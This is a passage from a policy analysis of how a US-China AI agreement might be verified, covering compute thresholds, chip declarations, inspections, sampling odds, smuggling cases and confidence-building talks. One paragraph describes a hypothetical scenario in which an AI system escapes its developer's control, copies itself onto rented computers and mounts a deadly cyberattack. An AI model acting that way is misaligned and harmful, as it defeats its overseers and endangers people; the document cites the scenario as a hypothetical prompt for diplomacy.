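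Scher and Thiergart see a complete shutdown as a measure for emergencies or transitions, because AI may be earning a lot of money or supporting critical services. Cutting power to a data centre that mixes AI with other computing would stop both. They therefore recommend building AI data centres separately from other computing and from sensitive military sites.

How long a site stays closed, or full of inspectors, depends on research that has been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that secure chips able to report their location were at least two years away. A year later, the MIRI draft repeated a 2024 estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls, counting from the new date, because Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They thought adding devices to existing chips might be faster, taking one to two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.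 In March 2026, MIRI still listed better protection against tampering as something engineers had to develop.

These delays strengthen the case against waiting for technology, but they also make it harder to promise that heavy inspection will be temporary. Research continues, though, and in May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

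Reopening a site to run existing models is safe only if those models are not dangerous themselves. The draft said in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. It also warned that checks would need to be more invasive if developers trained models that could do much of AI research before stopping, which is a large part of its case for stopping early. If a government waits for a more alarming model, inspectors may have to watch what every copy is doing instead of watching only for training.

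### Cost and secrecy

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information. They also accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but consider this less dangerous than an uncontrolled race.

At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 comparable chips for the example site would cost around $3 billion, not counting buildings and power. AI chips usually have a working life of only a few years, so a two-year closure could use up much of their value.

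The checks would also extend beyond data centres. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two within two years to offer the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where specialists work and place auditors in some organisations. Better chip technology could make visits to data centres less intrusive, but inspectors could not use it to confirm that a researcher had stopped working on a forbidden idea.

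Secrecy is a harder problem than cost. Scher and Thiergart consider some futures in which the code and weights at a data centre would be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft therefore allows different checks at different sites, so a military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the case for heavy inspection is that automated monitoring is not yet good enough. Until it is, a state with a secret site must admit the inspectors, switch the chips off or persuade its rival to accept weaker evidence. Accepting weaker evidence would make secret sites the obvious places to cheat.

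The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not go inside the factories. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent but acknowledge that AI would probably need more, including inspectors inside the data centres. They also note that American nuclear power plants each have two resident inspectors. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, however, so they are a weak precedent for letting in a rival's.

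### Why states might agree

A government that refuses one visit a year seems unlikely to accept permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues do not claim that it would under present conditions, and wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development. But they argue that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate them.

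Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which this change happens after an AI system escapes its developer's control, copies itself onto rented computers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The American and Chinese governments take the attack as a warning of worse to come. Each would like to slow down but fears that the other will not, so they agree on limits and on ways to verify them. *AI 2040* relies on a similar change of mind to get inspectors into data centres.

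The reply is somewhat persuasive because heavy inspection also offers a state more in return. It exposes many more of the state's secrets than the few a light check would, but it could show that the rival's largest sites have stopped training, whereas a light check would leave the state unsure about its rival. A government that feared its rival's next model might therefore refuse the light check and accept the heavy one.

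But both governments would have to be frightened at about the same time and draw the same conclusion. After a disaster, one might decide that it needed to build a controllable system before its rival built a worse one. In another of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, the fear is mostly on one side. China threatens war over a powerful American system, and the United States accepts monitoring that applies mainly to itself, which is closer to coercion than to a shared change of mind. The warning would also have to come early. If the system that caused the disaster could already do AI research, a treaty that only limited training would come too late.

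Governments would also have to keep agreeing after signing. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other side could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force, but inspectors would still not have access to the site.

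In a hypothetical path described in the draft's appendix on staged implementation, the two states begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. They then exchange confidential reports each year, give notice of large training runs and test ways of verifying chip use. The full treaty comes only after that. The example agreement, with its notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP, would belong to the preparatory period before the treaty.

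Supporters of heavy inspection can therefore accept gradual diplomacy, as long as nobody relies on weak checks to enforce a ban. They also need preparations to start early, because the draft's timetable puts inspectors at the largest data centres on the first day, which is possible only if governments already know where those centres are. Under the draft, governments would already be tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

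## The case against resting limits on verification

The gradual and inspection-first views disagree about the order of checks, but both assume that better checks bring an agreement closer. Daley doubts this, because better checks can also make the parties less likely to agree. Critics of Plan A argue that even excellent monitoring would not give either state a reason to stay in the deal. Others interpret the 2026 discussions between Washington and Beijing as an effort to avoid misunderstandings, with no limits to verify. These three objections are independent of one another.

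### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley starts from work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The size of this risk depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are visible industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

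Under the example agreement, checking whether any run exceeded the threshold would require sensitive records. At full use, the declared site performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 1.3 × 10^27 a year. If its owner reports only the yearly total, the rival cannot tell a dozen runs above the threshold from thousands of small jobs. Monthly totals have the same weakness, since a busy month comes to about 10^26 FLOP whether the site does one large run or many small jobs. The rival would need records of which chips worked together and on what. Those records would also show how fast the state can put 100,000 chips onto one project, where its bottlenecks are and perhaps which buildings do military work.

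So the owner withholds the records, and the rival remains in doubt. Better analysis could reduce that doubt, for example by comparing the site's reports with satellite images, power use and hiring. But Daley points out that the same analysis could reveal a laboratory's schedule from data that seemed harmless. The rival can also store the data and study it again in ten years with better AI systems. An owner who has to allow for this will assume the worst and release less. A technically stronger monitor can therefore leave the two sides with fewer terms that both would accept.

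Domestic politics then turns the doubt into a demand for more access. Here Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Engineers can measure an instrument's detection limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

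Opponents of a compute threshold could raise similar doubts. They could ask how large a hidden run the checks must catch, how to add up the compute in a run split among several companies, or when better algorithms will make the threshold obsolete. Some of these objections would expose real defects, and others would be meant to defeat the agreement. If officials responded to either kind by asking for more intrusive checks, they would revive the fear of spying and restart the cycle.

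### Whether private checks break the loop

Privacy-preserving methods address the first step of the loop. Suppose a sealed device at the example site reported once a month, and only on whether any undeclared run there had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If both governments believed the report, the rival would get its assurance without seeing the records, and the owner would have little reason to hold anything back.

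Daley says such a device needs "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether a statement is true, can limit what its own messages reveal. He also cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He regards filterability for a whole agreement, against a hostile state, as conjecture.

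Even a perfect device at the declared site would leave some of the loop in place. The rival's intelligence agencies would still have to look for a second site, and no protocol controls what they infer. The device also couldn't stop a legislator from demanding a lower threshold or faster detection. Private methods therefore help most with the exposure of secrets and least with the political pressure that comes from doubt. Daley concludes roughly the same, and expects safeguards to slow the loop without breaking it.

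For the political part, Daley proposes rules on how people may raise doubts. The parties would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds the tests, have others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive results, and new demands for access would have to rest on tested evidence. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he does not think AI allows that much time.

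Each step of the loop is plausible, but Daley does not show that it must keep growing. If a new device reduces doubt more than it adds fear, each round of demands should be smaller than the last, and the parties may reach agreement. Joint tests could help settle this. American and Chinese engineers would first agree on how large a hidden run a device must detect and how much information it may leak, and then try to build one. It would be strong evidence against Daley if a device passed and both governments left the standard alone, while a stricter standard after each success would support him.

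His reference agreement provides warning but does not cap training, and he thinks it makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected to win outright would have no reason to give its rival notice, no matter how private the device was.

### What monitoring cannot supply

This last difficulty is the main subject of Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an obligation, but "cannot determine why either state should continue accepting the agreement" when technology, leaders and relative power change. Fear of the same danger is not enough, because the two states would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military.

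Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. But if the terms preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see them as an attempt to contain China. He also doubts that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the danger. They might understand it fully and still prefer less capable AI under their own control to a stronger international system that exposed their research.

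Each government would also have to do what it is worst at. China can direct companies and build quickly, but independent auditors and candid disclosure of military-linked work do not suit its political system. The United States has strong courts and private expertise, but its president cannot simply reorganise privately owned laboratories and data centres. Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks the scenario gives both countries the best features of both systems.

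Friedman also objects to the word "trustless", which Scott Alexander uses in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* for a deal that neither side can break even if it wants to. Friedman argues that the parties would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the body that settles disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Core work on physical inspection and on stopping leaks through indirect signals had either not started or was behind schedule.

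He is right that "trustless" is an overstatement. But a government can more easily trust a device its own engineers have taken apart than a rival's promise, so moving trust from promises to devices still has some value. Monitoring also removes one common reason for leaving an agreement, the suspicion that the other side is already cheating. It cannot help when a government decides it would do better outside the agreement even if the other side is complying.

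Plan A does not claim that its deal would be stable. Friedman reports that the paper's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant from year to year, that is about 6 per cent a year, or about 28 per cent over the five years of work that Harack and colleagues expect verification to need. The example agreement requires much less of its parties than Plan A, so its yearly risk may be lower, but they would also have less to lose by leaving.

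Plan A relies on a threat, called mutually assured compute destruction, to keep states in the agreement. Each country would put data centres where the other could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada, for example, and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman replies that vulnerable assets can tempt a government to strike first, or to strike during a false alarm. A blogger's critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the alarm about a dangerous AI system would come from experts who disagree with one another.

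The blogger's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators see no problem, American ones want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. International agreements normally exist to replace this sort of contest. The blogger cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to allow outcomes other than those the more powerful side could impose.

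A member of the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. Even without one, the member argued, open research and the mutual threat would improve on the present situation, and governments could handle disputes case by case. The member conceded that the argument about China's motives weakens if China catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. In that case the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind usually does. This explains why one side or the other will often want an agreement, but not why both would want one at the same time.

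The best evidence against Friedman would be an AI agreement that both states kept after the lead changed hands or a new president took office. He still supports research on verification, and would start with measures such as mutual notifications, managed access to declared civilian clusters, reversible concessions and fixed notice periods for withdrawal. That puts him close to the gradual view, and the example agreement would fit his list fairly well.

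The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects more broadly that the whole arms-control model is a category error (NIPP, 2026). Counting and capping suit weapons, it argues, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. Inspectors could count chips, but a state that capped its chips would be limiting much of its economy along with any weapon. The objection is therefore serious for a treaty like MIRI's and much weaker for the example agreement, which caps nothing.

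### Surveillance as a cost of verification

Some opponents of Plan A care less about whether the checks would work than about how governments would use them. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, nearly all AI use would run on computers where optical taps gave governments physical access to readable text. Since most of the economy runs on AI in the scenario, officials could look into almost anything.

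Plan A does provide for "zero data retention", under which companies do not store what users type, but the blogger finds the protection thin. The plan would cap fully protected consumer use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with partial protection and 100 billion with none, so the fully protected share would be about a millionth of the unprotected one. The plan also has elaborate penalties for a state that leaves the deal, but none for a state that secretly starts keeping the data.

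Alexander answers that the chip rules are ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of Xanax and other controlled medicines already do. He guesses that the AI chip business would go from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, while most people would notice little. He adds that companies already monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who, months later, killed eight people in Canada.

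He concedes that Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that it might temporarily require a tax on consumer hardware. He also admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and omit those that spread it.

This is a good answer to people who object to registering chips, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's conversations. It is less convincing about the taps. A device with access to readable text can be misused whatever the policy is, and existing monitoring by companies is a poor argument for giving governments direct access as well. The AI Futures Project has a better reply. The group says the plan would still work acceptably with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention, and even without the ban on open-weight models. It also argues that surveillance would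 be worse in a race that left fewer companies and countries with advanced AI and gave the public less insight into it.

If that concession holds, designers could avoid the most intrusive surveillance. Engineers could test this by trying to build a device that can reliably tell training from running finished models without access to the text. The example agreement covers only training runs, so it would need nothing more intrusive.

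### Confidence-building in place of limits

Rivals that cannot agree on verified limits can still try to avoid accidents. In September 2026, American officials proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, evaluates this and the related steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and which the United States and the Soviet Union also used to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that the steps are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

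The record up to November supports her description. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November, and there would also be a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese statement that Lonergan quotes is more general, covering continued dialogue, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

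On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, the incident channel was still not working, and the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters.

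The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* summarises the Chinese account, which promised closer cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

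The understanding goes further than a confidence-building measure in that it would restrict what the two militaries may do. But without a text or any way to check compliance, neither government could show that the other had broken it.

Washington's wider position was unclear. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. In the same week, his administration tightened controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

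Several specialists would keep the talks modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against approaching the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, and considers even shared red lines unrealistic in the next phase. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model, and concludes that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides gain something practical. On the Chinese side, an article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, proposes starting with misuse by non-state groups and measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. An early-December opinion piece in Global Times, *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, likewise suggests safety testing of models and joint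 work against cybercrime.

An incident channel can work without verification because the sender often wants the other side to believe the message. A government whose AI system has accidentally broken into a foreign network has good reason to say so before its rival retaliates. But if the example agreement dropped its checks and kept only the duty to give notice of training runs, a state that wanted to hide a run above 10^26 FLOP would not report it. Confidence-building can therefore replace verified limits when the danger is a misunderstanding, but does little against concealment.

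Modest steps can also become outdated. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks a comprehensive deal may be too ambitious, but he warns that settling only what the two sides can agree on today could lock them into rules that new technology makes obsolete. He thinks doing nothing would be even worse.

Lonergan's description would no longer be accurate if the United States and China signed a limit on AI with an agreed way to verify compliance. The case for confidence-building would be weaker if a serious incident occurred and neither government used the channel.

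## What declarations, data exchange and site visits can show

The example agreement, unlike an incident channel, has to work even when a government wants to hide something. In the first two stages, the rival can check a declaration only against other people's records and what inspectors find at the site. These checks work well for counting chips at a known address, but much less well for determining what the chips compute or finding undeclared sites.

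### What a declaration contains

Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The list of clusters is less sensitive, because an address and a chip count do not help a rival build a better model. A full account of use would include model weights, training data and code, so companies would submit it only through technology that keeps it confidential. Because most of that technology belongs to the later stages, an early declaration would mainly cover hardware, with a short notice of each planned run.

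*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) adapts the IAEA's physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises its material by type, quantity, form and location, to AI hardware. A data centre would list its chips along with its processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list to the verifying body in confidence. Listing the other equipment makes lying harder, because an owner who understates the number of chips must also explain the surplus cooling. Krawec thinks the idea would be hard to carry out soon because no international body has the power to demand such lists, but the example agreement could create that power.

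The declaration for the example site might contain:

- the address, the owner and a floor plan;
- 100,000 chips of a named type, in 12,500 servers of eight, with a serial number for each;
- a power capacity of 120 megawatts, assuming about 6 megawatts for every 5,000 chips;
- one planned run of just over 10^26 FLOP, with a start date and a length of about 29 days on all the chips.

These entries have to be consistent with each other. If the owner announced that the same run would take 60 days on all the chips, the rival could ask what the site was doing for the other half of that time. A slow run might have an innocent cause, such as poor software, but the owner would have to explain the delay.

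### Comparing the declaration with other records

According to Krawec, the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with outside sources, such as news reports and information from other states. Someone checking a data centre could do the same with the records below. Wasil and colleagues suggested most of the ways to evade these checks.

| Record | Lie it could expose | How a state might get round it |
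|---|---|---|
| Sales and delivery papers | An owner declares fewer chips than it received | Forge the papers, or buy through several resellers |
| Customs data | A country has imported far more chips than its declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| Payment records | A supposedly unrelated company is equipping a data centre | Pay through shell companies |
| Electricity data | A site runs more chips than its owner declared | Disguise the power use, or build inside a power plant |
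| Satellite images, including infrared | A large data centre is missing from the declaration | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea |

Delivery records are the most direct check on a chip count. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an auditor taking a random sample of chips and checking the export licence against the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the warehouse's record of what arrived. They rate the method's effectiveness as low. A few large distributors sell to many small resellers, so foreign companies soon hold the relevant records, and a determined buyer can forge documents. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes an alleged five-point strategy for exploiting and avoiding customs controls.

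Avellar and Grunewald write about American export controls, which foreign governments may have no interest in helping to enforce. Under a treaty, both governments could order companies to keep these papers and hand them over. That would help against smugglers, but a government that was itself cheating could order companies to forge them.

Electricity data could reveal extra chips at a declared site. If the owner secretly added 10,000 chips, power use at full load would rise from about 120 to 132 megawatts. A meter on the supply line would show the increase unless the owner slowed the declared chips to compensate. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could also convert energy use into a rough number of FLOP, although coarse readings may reveal only large violations. Checking a threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs finer readings, because rough estimates for the same busy month could fall on either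 side of it.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 12 megawatts. Hundreds of ordinary data centres draw at least that much, so analysts would struggle to identify it by size alone. A hidden copy of the declared site, at 120 megawatts, would be much easier to spot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly says that governments would very probably know about large clusters under an agreement, but that a cheat might keep small data centres that nobody monitors.

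Some of this evidence comes from national technical means, which the parties can agree not to obstruct. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. They found ten clauses that forbid interfering with such monitoring and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The example agreement is also bilateral, so its negotiators could copy the wording.

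Intelligence agencies may also be better than inspectors at finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that hiding a site from one detection method can expose it to another. For example, a state that put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone there could reveal the project.

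### What inspectors do at the site

Avellar and Grunewald set out an inspection procedure that would also suit the example agreement. Before the visit, the owner sends the list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery logs and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check the identities of those staff, then choose servers at random from the list. They find each server in the building, read its serial number, look for signs of tampering and confirm that it works. They photograph what they have checked, recording the time and place in each picture, and report any discrepancy.

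Inspectors could start visiting a new site before it is finished. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's visits to facilities under construction, which confirm that a building matches its plans. Inspectors who had seen the site being built would be less likely to miss a room of undeclared servers.

Smuggling allegations show why reading serial numbers is not enough. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. The men allegedly hid this from the manufacturer by filling a South-East Asian warehouse with non-working replicas, which numbered in the thousands according to Fortune (2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly prepared for a US Commerce Department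 check in December 2025. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, reattached them and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). If private smugglers could do this, a state could do it better. Inspectors would have a good chance of exposing such replicas by switching the servers on and giving them a task, though this takes longer than checking labels. Avellar and Grunewald would screen the servers by serial number and have a powered-on chip confirm its identity cryptographically, a method from the third stage.

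Inspectors can leave cameras and seals in place between visits. Each seal has its own number and shows whether anyone has opened the container or cabinet it closes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, notes that nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 seals. Seals would suit chips in storage, but technicians have to open working servers to repair them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American computing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the example site would replace about 450 chips a year, more than one a day. Without a record and camera footage of each replacement, inspectors could learn very little from a broken seal.

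### How much a sample shows

Checking all 12,500 servers would take a long time, so suppose that the inspectors choose 60 at random. If 5 per cent of the servers are misdeclared, because they are replicas or hold fewer chips than the owner stated, each one checked has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance of finding at least one bad server is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

If only 1 per cent are misdeclared, it falls to:

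1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45 per cent

To get back to a 95 per cent chance of detection, the inspectors would have to check about 300 servers. These figures assume that they recognise every bad server they check. If the replicas fool them half the time, the chances of detection with 60 checks fall to about 78 per cent and 26 per cent.

Missing the smaller violation is less serious because it involves only 1,000 chips, one per cent of the site, which would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP elsewhere. To equip a hidden site with 10,000 chips, the owner would have to take a tenth of the declared site's chips, and a sample of 60 servers would reveal this about 99.8 per cent of the time. Taking 1,000 chips from each of ten similar sites would be almost as likely to be detected if inspectors checked 60 servers at each.

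An owner who wanted to cheat would therefore do best to leave the declared site alone and secretly buy other chips, because a sample drawn from their own list could not include those chips.

The calculation also depends on inspectors drawing the serial numbers after they arrive and stopping anyone from moving equipment until they finish. Otherwise, staff could carry a few working servers from rack to rack ahead of them.

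### Why inspectors cannot see the computation

Even if all 60 servers are genuine and running at full power, the inspectors still do not know whether the site is training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. The servers look much the same in each case. The work consists of tiny electrical changes inside sealed chips, billions of times a second, and people need software to read them. That software runs on the owner's machines, which the owner can program to display a false account.

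Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine records of large training runs and of each chip's activity, but they warn that an owner could also falsify these logs. To detect a forbidden run, inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity, and states would first have to agree on how manufacturers build those chips.

Measurements from outside the chips help a little. According to the MIRI draft, power use, heat and network traffic should give "some clues" about what a data centre is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to classify work from such measurements when a state is trying to disguise it. According to Baker and colleagues, even undisguised work may reveal only whether the chips are developing a model or running one, not which kind of model it is.

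Chemical inspectors can more easily tell a violation from legitimate use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding sarin therefore establishes a violation, but an inspector who finds 100,000 busy chips still does not know whether they are being used for something prohibited.

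Counting chips can still settle some cases. At 40 per cent efficiency, a site needs nearly 8,000 chips to complete 10^26 FLOP within a year. If inspectors confirm that a site has only 3,000, they can rule out such a run there without knowing what the chips are used for, unless the site is sharing the run with others. For larger sites, the count only gives an upper limit on how much computation the site could have done.

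### Asking the staff

Staff at a site know things that inspectors cannot see. If the owner denies having trained a large model in March, inspectors could separately ask the engineers, the repair staff and the person who schedules the work what the chips were used for that month. A false story is harder to keep consistent when many people have to tell it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 on Google DeepMind's Gemini.

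Whistleblower programmes rely on people who want to report a violation, rather than on people giving something away by mistake, as interviews do. Employees can report a violation only if they know what their company has declared, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of the declarations in confidence. They also suggest anonymous reporting, rewards, and regular meetings in person in case an employer blocks other contact. Wasil and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent from finance, in which three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

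But American law protected those three. An engineer who reports a secret state project to a foreign inspector may face prison, where they could make little use of a reward paid abroad. The state could also limit the project to a small, carefully chosen group. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to interview. To protect trade secrets, they propose restricting interviews to agreed topics, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask staff.

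### Video instead of a visit

A government that refuses foreign inspectors might accept video inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe both fixed cameras and walkthroughs in which an employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions. They rate video inspection as moderately effective and physical inspection as highly effective, although physical visits cost more and are more intrusive.

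The owner could deceive the auditor by showing a different site or something artificial. In the Super Micro case, Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the auditor was away enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. AI systems may also be able to generate convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist.

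To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor control the encrypted video link and give unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras would each have a cryptographic identity and be placed where other cameras could film anyone tampering with them. These measures help show that the video is live, but a remote auditor still cannot test whether a label is loose, explore a corridor outside the camera's view or talk to an engineer without the manager listening.

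Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the verifier name a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. They rate this method as highly effective too. Under the example agreement, it would spare the owner a site visit and show that the chips were probably in the country when the request came. It would not show which building the chips came from, and embassy staff would have to be able to recognise a replica.

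### When inspectors come

Four routine visits a year leave about 91 days between them. The owner could start a 29-day run the day after the inspectors left and finish it two months before they returned. If the visits came on random days instead, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that at least one fell during a particular 29-day run. Even if a visit did fall during the run, the inspectors would find the site busy, as they would expect on most days.

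Wasil and colleagues describe two alternatives to periodic visits: continuous inspection, which the MIRI draft relies on, and challenge inspections, which one side can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections. They are useful against a suspected hidden site because a building full of undeclared servers is itself a violation. At a declared site, inspectors would arrive quickly but would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

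Under the Uppsala proposal, a new international organisation would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies supply voluntarily. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and extra visits when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this automatic trigger because states have historically avoided formal challenges when a great power protected the suspected violator.

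In the example agreement, this could help most with a hidden site of 10,000 chips, because its 290-day run would give the monitors time to notice an unexplained load of 12 megawatts. An automatic rule would also spare the rival from having to make a public accusation on weak evidence. But the suspected state may control its own grid data, and the two governments would have to agree on how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. If they set the level too low, inspectors would spend their time visiting ordinary industrial sites, such as aluminium plants.

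Staffing is another weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive.

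The table applies these findings to the example agreement, assuming four visits a year with 60 servers checked on each visit. "Deterred" means a cheater runs a real risk of discovery but might succeed.

| Violation | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 10,000 chips out of the declared site | Caught | A sample would almost certainly include a missing or fake server |
| Moving 1,000 chips out of the declared site | Deterred | The chance of discovery is about 45 per cent a visit, or less if the replicas are good |
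| Building a hidden site with 100,000 chips | Probably caught | It would need about 120 megawatts, large purchases and many workers |
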